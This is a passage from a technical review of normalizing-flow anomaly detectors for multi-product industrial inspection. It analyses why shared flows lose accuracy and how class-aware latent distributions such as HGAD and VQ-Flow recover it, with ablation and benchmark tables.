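The most important result is that a flow trained only on faces assigns much higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces. Flows trained on pixels can therefore fail this way without varied training data. In defect detection, the problem to explain is the change from training on one product to training on many. An explanation that applies equally to single-product and multi-product flows cannot account for that change.

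The entropy identity makes this precise. Let P be the normal test features of one product and Q the defective ones. H(P) and H(Q) describe the data, so they are the same whether a single-product flow or a shared flow scores the images. When researchers replace one flow with the other, only the KL terms can change:

change in the advantage of normal inputs = change in KL(Q‖p) − change in KL(P‖p).

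Entropy therefore cannot explain why the shared flow does worse. By the log K bound, a perfect shared model would usually leave the likelihood advantage of normal inputs almost unchanged. The identity fails if the features lie exactly on a surface, and it covers only averages, while the AUROC also depends on spread. Within those limits, it implies that estimation error is the cause, except for defects that look normal for another product.

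The argument about coordinates applies only partly here. Both flows use the same feature coordinates, so the choice of features cannot cause the loss, but each flow learns its own latent coordinates. A shared flow may therefore place defects no longer far from the origin, even if its density in feature space is good, and this affects detectors that score by the latent vector alone.

A two-sided typicality test would also help little. It helps when anomalies have likelihoods above the normal range, as house numbers do, but CS-Flow's AUROC of about 40% on cables and pills means that the likelihoods of normal and anomalous images still overlap heavily.

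Kirichenko and colleagues' proposition also applies fully to flows trained on many classes. Normal features from 15 products don't determine the density at defective ones, and misplacing a small amount of probability barely raises the loss. The proposition holds for a single product too, so something else must explain why shared training places the probability worse. Channel relations common to all products may dominate the fit, or directions along which the features hardly vary may carry growing weight. Duarte and colleagues report that flows trained with a Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions along one-dimensional projections, are less sensitive to such directions and detect anomalies better.

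None of the studies of corrected scores discussed here tested those scores on a multi-class flow for defect detection. Kim and Yoon, like Bomatter and colleagues, used small images and flows trained on a single dataset. Yao and colleagues add a class-related term to the likelihood in their multi-class detector, but that term depends on the class centres they built into the flow.

SPEM would probably add little in a factory, since its strength is comparing features with a stored set of normal ones, which PatchCore already does without a flow. The latent test could be applied to the several hundred channels at each location, but its check for correlations assumes the elements have an order, and channels have none. The most revealing experiment would be a likelihood ratio, in which an engineer trains a second flow on features of unrelated photographs and subtracts its log-likelihood from that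 of the shared flow. If detection recovered, this would suggest that relations common to all images had been hiding the defects. If it didn't, the shared flow has probably lost the distinction between normal and defective products in some other way.

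## Class-aware latent distributions as a remedy

A flow with a single Gaussian base has to fit the separate clusters of many products into one connected mass. Two groups have made this easier by giving each kind of product its own region of latent space. Yao and colleagues use class labels for this, while Zhou and colleagues have the model learn the groups. Both methods recover most of the accuracy lost in shared training. Their ablations suggest that class information matters at least as much as a better density estimate.

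### A Gaussian for each class

Yao and colleagues call their detector HGAD. It runs a separate flow for each level of the feature extractor, and it replaces the standard Gaussian with a mixture base that has one Gaussian per class:

p_Z(z) = sum over classes y of p(y) * N(z; μ_y, I).

Training adjusts the centre μ_y of each class and its weight p(y). All the Gaussians have variance 1 in every direction. The mixture loss is the usual negative log-likelihood with this base:

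L_g = average of [ −log Σ_y p(y) exp(−½‖z − μ_y‖²) − log |det J| ] + (d/2) log 2π.

In the earlier example, where a feature is near +2 in one class and −2 in the other, a class-blind flow with a single Gaussian had to halve the feature. With one latent Gaussian per class, centred at +10 and −10, the same flow can multiply every value by five. Each class is then centred on its own Gaussian with variance 1, and the average log-likelihood is −0.50, as good as the exact pooled density. The value 0, which neither class takes, is ten standard deviations from both centres.

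The mixture accounts for differences between class averages, but not for differences in spread, such as those between tiles and carpets. Both Gaussians have the same variance, so the coupling layers still have to distinguish tiles from carpets and expand the tile features more.

### Why the centres can merge

The mixture loss doesn't use the class labels. For each latent vector z, it pulls every centre towards z in proportion to the probability that z belongs to that centre. It has no term that pushes centres apart. If two centres with equal weights coincide, every example pulls them equally, so they never separate.

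Merging doesn't always raise the loss either. In the example, it raises the loss by 1.6 nats if the flow can't tell the classes apart, but not at all if the flow can fit the data exactly with one Gaussian. Yao and colleagues warn that the centres may collapse into one, though they don't report how far apart the trained centres were with and without a remedy. In their pseudocode, each coordinate of a class's centre starts at the class's number plus standard Gaussian noise, so the centres begin well apart.

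Their remedy is a loss based on mutual information, which measures how much the latent vector reveals about the class. Let q(y | z) be the probability that the mixture assigns to the true class y of an example:

q(y | z) = p(y) exp(−½‖z − μ_y‖²) / Σ_k p(k) exp(−½‖z − μ_k‖²).

The loss is the negative mutual information,

L_mi = −average of [ log q(y | z) − log p(y) ].

Apart from the log p(y) term, this is the standard loss for a classifier that assigns z to a class by its distance from the centres. The loss pulls z and the centre of its class together and pushes away the other centres, most strongly those closest to z. This push fades once the classes no longer overlap.

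Adding L_g and L_mi with equal weights gives ordinary maximum likelihood for a flow with known class labels, though Yao and colleagues do not point this out. The sums over classes cancel, leaving the average of ½‖z − μ_y‖² − log |det J|, plus the constant. HGAD gives L_mi a weight of 100, so it separates the classes much more strongly than maximum likelihood with known labels would.

A third loss reduces ambiguity without using labels. It computes the probability that z belongs to each class from the distances to the centres, then minimises the entropy of these probabilities. The entropy is zero if z clearly belongs to one class and log 15 if all 15 are equally likely.

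### Several centres within a class, and the final score

The normal examples of one product can also form several groups, so HGAD gives each class ten centres. Yao and colleagues found that training all the centres at once gave much worse results and made the loss undefined, because the latent vectors start so far from the centres that their densities round to zero. Instead, they learn one main centre per class and describe the others by their offsets from it. A fourth loss, the negative log-likelihood under the mixture for the example's own class, trains the offsets without moving the main centre. Training uses only L_g and L_mi for the first few epochs, then adds the other two losses once the main centres are distinct. This schedule raised the image-level AUROC on MVTec AD from 96.5% to 97.7%.

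To score a test image, HGAD combines two quantities at each location:

1. The log-likelihood under the centres of the image's own class, including the log-determinant. This requires the class label.
2. The class entropy, computed from the distances to the main centres of all classes. This does not require the label.

The detector turns the likelihood and the entropy into anomaly maps, sums each over the feature levels and multiplies the two. This is meant to catch defects that land between classes, where the entropy is high, and defects that land in a sparse part of their own class, where the likelihood is low. As printed, the formula can make both maps negative at a very normal location, which would make their product positive, so the code presumably rescales the maps first.

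### Accuracy with each component

The table shows how AUROC on MVTec AD changes with the components, in percent.

| Version of the detector | Image level | Pixel level |
|---|---|---|
| One centre for all classes | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| One fixed centre per class | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| Learned mixture, one centre per class | 94.5 | 96.7 |
| Learned mixture and mutual-information loss | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Fixed class centres and several centres within each class | 96.3 | 97.1 |
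| Learned mixture, mutual-information loss and several centres within each class | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| The same, with the weight of L_mi raised from 10 to 100 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

The number of centres within a class matters little, with scores between 97.4% and 97.7% for three to 20 centres. With one model per dataset, HGAD scored 94.9% on BTAD, 87.1% on the colour images of MVTec 3D and 97.1% on VisA. One model for the union of all 40 classes scored 93.5%, which is 1.4 points below the class-weighted average of the four separate models. The same merger lowered CFLOW-AD's score by 29 points and UniAD's by about four. This is the best evidence that class-aware training prevents the collapse, although it comes from the group that reported the collapse.

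The first step in the table, from 89.0% to 93.1%, is the least certain. Yao and colleagues report the same 89.0% for the public implementation of CFLOW-AD. HGAD is supposed to add only class centres to that detector, but it has 30.8 million trainable parameters to CFLOW-AD's 24.7 million, and 150 centres would account for well under one million of the difference. Yao and colleagues don't say whether the two detectors used the same feature extractor, and CFLOW-AD trained for twice as many epochs. The gain from class centres could therefore be smaller than four points.

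The last step, from 97.7% to 98.4%, may be slightly optimistic. The paper mentions no separate validation images, so the weight of 100 was probably chosen because it worked best on the test images. AUROC rose with every increase in that weight from 1 to 100, the largest value tested, but stayed between 98.3% and 98.4% as the weight of the mixture loss varied from 0.5 to 10. Detection therefore depended more on separating the classes than on fitting the density.

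### Much of the gain comes from class entropy

Yao and colleagues also scored the trained detector with each of its two quantities alone, using a weight of 10 for L_mi.

| Score | Image level | Pixel level |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood alone | 94.4 | 97.1 |
| Class entropy alone | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Both | 97.7 | 97.6 |

The likelihood alone scores 5.4 points higher than the single-centre detector, and that gain includes any effect of the doubtful first step. Adding the entropy brings another 3.3 points. The entropy alone detects defective images better than the likelihood alone, even though it isn't a density.

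The formula helps explain this. The entropy depends on differences between the squared distances from z to the centres. The term ‖z‖² is the same in each distance and cancels, so only the position of z along the lines joining the centres matters. For 15 classes, these lines span at most 14 dimensions. HGAD's loss does not stop the log-determinant from growing along directions in which normal features hardly vary, but the entropy leaves out the log-determinant, so this growth cannot directly affect the score.

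So the entropy score works because a defect makes the product harder to identify at that location. An ordinary classifier trained to identify the product from the same frozen features might achieve much of the same result without a flow, but Yao and colleagues don't test one. Without that comparison, the 98.4% is good evidence that HGAD detects anomalies well but weaker evidence that a mixture base repairs the likelihood.

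### The use of class labels

HGAD needs the class of each image in training, and its likelihood score needs the class at test time too. Yao and colleagues argue that this requires no extra labeling, because existing datasets are already sorted by product and training one model per product requires the same sorting. The labels identify only the product, not defects. They also note that PMAD, another multi-class detector, uses class information, while UniAD and OmniAL use noise or artificial defects during training. For unsorted images, they suggest clustering or comparing each image with a few reference images of every product.

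The answer is reasonable for a production line, where the operator normally knows which product is passing the camera, but it is less convincing as a defence of the comparison. Their own summary lists UniAD and OmniAL as methods that don't need the classes to be separated, and the shared FastFlow and CFLOW-AD models had no class input. The comparison lacks a flow that receives the class label as an extra input but keeps a single Gaussian base, which would separate the value of the label from that of the mixture.

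HGAD also works only on the classes it was trained on. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can flag normal examples of a new product as anomalies, because the examples' features match none of the learned classes.

### VQ-Flow finds the groups without labels

Zhou and colleagues designed VQ-Flow for training images without class labels. It adds vector quantization to MSFlow, which means replacing a vector with the closest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. The detector works as follows:

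1. It averages the extractor's highest-level features over the image and compresses them into a summary of 256 numbers.
2. It replaces the summary with the closest of 32 learned prototypes. The prototype acts as an automatic class label.
3. At each location, it subtracts the prototype and a position code from the local features and replaces the remainder with the closest of 512 learned patterns. Adding the prototype and position code back gives a quantized version of the local features.
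4. The coupling layers receive these quantized features as an extra input when they compute s and t.
5. Two small networks turn the prototype into the mean and variance of the Gaussian that the latent vectors should follow.

The codebooks and the flows train together. Zhou and colleagues plotted the prototypes for MVTec AD at different codebook sizes. With eight prototypes, some covered several products. Using 16 came closest to one prototype per product, and with 32, some products had several prototypes. The AUROC barely changed between eight and 64 prototypes, so the detector doesn't need to recover the exact product classes.

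The table gives the ablation results on MVTec AD, in percent. The baseline of 97.5% is a little higher than the 97.3% in the paper's main comparison.

| Version of the detector | Image level | Pixel level |
|---|---|---|
| MSFlow with a single Gaussian base | 97.52 | 97.43 |
| Base predicted from the unquantized summary | 53.46 | 52.11 |
| Prototype as an extra input to the flow | 98.54 | 97.82 |
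| Local patterns as an extra input, without prototypes | 97.68 | 97.67 |
| Prototype as an extra input, and base predicted from it | 99.13 | 97.93 |
| The same, with local patterns | 99.51 | 98.24 |
| The same, with position codes | 99.52 | 98.32 |

Conditioning the flow on an image's prototype removes about 40% of the baseline's ranking errors, even with a single Gaussian as the base distribution. Adapting the base distribution to the prototype then adds 0.6 points, and using local patterns adds another 0.4.

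VQ-Flow scored 99.5% with one shared model, almost matching the 99.6% it scored with a separate model per product. It also improved on the shared MSFlow's weak categories, raising the score from 89.7% to 99.1% on cables and from 90.6% to 98.4% on screws. On VisA, the shared VQ-Flow scored 95.9%, better than MSFlow with a separate model per product (95.2%). The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with five normal classes, from 69.1% to 88.6%.

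### The collapse to 53%

In one version, Zhou and colleagues predicted the mean and variance of the base distribution directly from the 256-number summary, without a codebook. Detection fell to near chance. They argue that adapting the base cannot work without first distinguishing the concepts in the data. The formulas suggest a more specific cause, but the experiments don't test it.

The extractor computes the summary from the same lower-level features that the flows model, so the score measures how likely the features are given a summary of themselves. If an image has a defect, the summary can include it, and the base distribution can adapt to it.

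In an extreme case, suppose the flow leaves a value x unchanged, and the base has mean μ = x and standard deviation σ = 0.001. The Gaussian formula then gives every input, normal or defective, a log-score of −0.92 + 6.91 = 5.99, which is about 400 when exponentiated. A probability density can't equal 400 everywhere, because it must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs. The training loss therefore no longer measures the fit of a normalized density, and it has no lower bound because σ can shrink further.

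The same could happen in the real detector. The flow can arrange some latent elements so that the summary determines them exactly, and the predicted σ for those elements can then shrink towards zero. Defective images also satisfy this relation, because the extractor computes their summaries the same way. These terms would dominate the score and carry no information about defects, much like the directions behind an exploding determinant. Zhou and colleagues report no loss curve or predicted variances for this version, so an ordinary numerical failure is also possible.

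A codebook limits how far the score can exceed a proper log-density. For each prototype k, the flow and its base define a proper density p(x | k). The score uses only the density for the prototype that the image selects, which can't exceed the sum of all 32 densities. The log-score is therefore at most log 32, or 3.5 nats, above the log-density of an equal mixture of the 32, which is a proper density. That excess is small in a feature space with several hundred dimensions. The codebook of local patterns raises the limit by up to log 512, or 6.2 nats, for each location in each of the three grids. The limit is still finite, whereas the unquantized summary has none.

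### Four related approaches

SANFlow gives each location its own latent variance to allow for variation across the image. Kim and colleagues found it difficult to predict the mean as well, so they fixed it at 0 for normal regions. This fits the explanation above, because a base distribution whose mean cannot follow the latent vector is less able to assign high likelihood to a defect. Kim and colleagues also penalise predicted variances that deviate too far from a chosen distribution. They give the flow examples of anomalies by pasting altered patches into normal images, and train it to map those regions to a Gaussian with mean 1.

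Road scenes contain many kinds of normal object, and a flow can learn from their labels without needing labels at test time. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) trained flows on the 19 classes of a driving dataset. The class conditions the coupling layers and also selects a learned Gaussian in the base. At test time, the detector sums the likelihoods over all the classes, weighted by how common each one is, so the score remains a proper density. Average precision, which rewards ranking anomalous pixels above normal ones, was 58.0% without class information, 68.1% with it in the coupling layers alone, and 68.7% with it in the base as well. Fixing the class centres instead of learning them gave 67.9%. As in VQ-Flow, most of the benefit came from conditioning the flow on the class, and a separate Gaussian for each class added little.

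Training on outliers gives the flow examples of anomalies, which maximum likelihood never uses. *FlowCLAS* (Lee, Leveugle and colleagues, 2024) pastes objects from everyday photographs into driving scenes. It trains the flow by maximum likelihood on the normal parts and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls latent vectors of the same kind together and pushes normal and pasted ones apart. On a benchmark of lost objects on roads, average precision rose from 62.6% without outliers to 80.7% with the full method. Simply lowering the likelihood of the outliers gave 77.9%. The test score uses only the latent density, without the log-determinant. Adding the contrastive loss to FastFlow on images of a space station raised average precision from 29.1% to 40.8%, but it also doubled the false alarm rate needed to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, from 41.7% to 84.9%. The gains may not carry over to factory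 inspection, because pasted objects look very different from scratches.

HGAD can't handle new products. *ResAD++* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) changes the input to the flow instead of the base distribution. For each feature of a test image, the detector finds the closest feature in a few normal reference images of the same product and subtracts it. The remainders of normal features lie near zero for any product, so a single standard Gaussian is enough. On MVTec AD, remainders averaged 0.077 in absolute value for normal features and 0.392 for defective ones. With four reference images per product, a flow trained on VisA scored 70.6% on MVTec AD with the original features, 82.2% with the remainders and 90.8% with the full method. With eight reference images and a stronger feature extractor, the full method reached 98.6% without training on MVTec AD. The training does use labelled defects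 from the other dataset, and the reference images give the detector the product's identity.

### How flows compare with other multi-class detectors

The table gives image-level AUROCs in percent for one model per dataset. The HGAD and OmniAL figures for MVTec AD and the HGAD figure for VisA come from Yao and colleagues. The rest come from a September 2024 comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

| Detector | How it works | MVTec AD | VisA |
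|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-Flow | Flow with learned codebooks | 99.5 | 95.9 |
| Uniformaly | Distances to stored normal features | 99.2 | not given |
| HGAD | Flow with labelled class centres | 98.4 | 97.1 |
| HVQ-Trans | Reconstruction with codebooks | 98.0 | 93.2 |
| MSFlow | Flow without class information | 97.3 | 93.1 |
| DiAD | Reconstruction with a diffusion model | 97.2 | 86.8 |
| OmniAL | Reconstruction with artificial defects | 97.2 | 87.8 |
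| UniAD | Reconstruction with a transformer | 96.5 | 91.9 |

Class-aware flows were among the best multi-class detectors in 2024. VQ-Flow processed 33 images a second, compared with about one for Uniformaly. Their ranking depends partly on the feature extractor. VQ-Flow scored 99.1% with Wide ResNet-50, but with the smaller ResNet-18 it scored no better than UniAD.

The newer multi-class detectors listed in the ResAD++ paper, including MambaAD, Dinomaly and INP-Former, are not flows. None of the studies discussed here compares them with HGAD or VQ-Flow, so it is uncertain how flows rank in industrial inspection in 2026. On MVTec AD, the remaining differences would be small because VQ-Flow is already within half a point of a perfect score.

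In September 2026, Delić and colleagues reported that their flow-based detector reached an average precision of 95.5% for small obstacles on the road, compared with 95.1% for the best earlier method. On larger anomalies, it scored 95.9%, compared with 96.3% for UNO, a detector trained with outliers. Part of this accuracy comes from SAM 3, a large segmentation model that smooths the scores within each object and removes false alarms on familiar surfaces such as road and sky. On the benchmark of lost objects, the flows scored 60.4% without SAM 3 and 81.3% with it, while UNO scored 81.8% without it and 89.1% with it.
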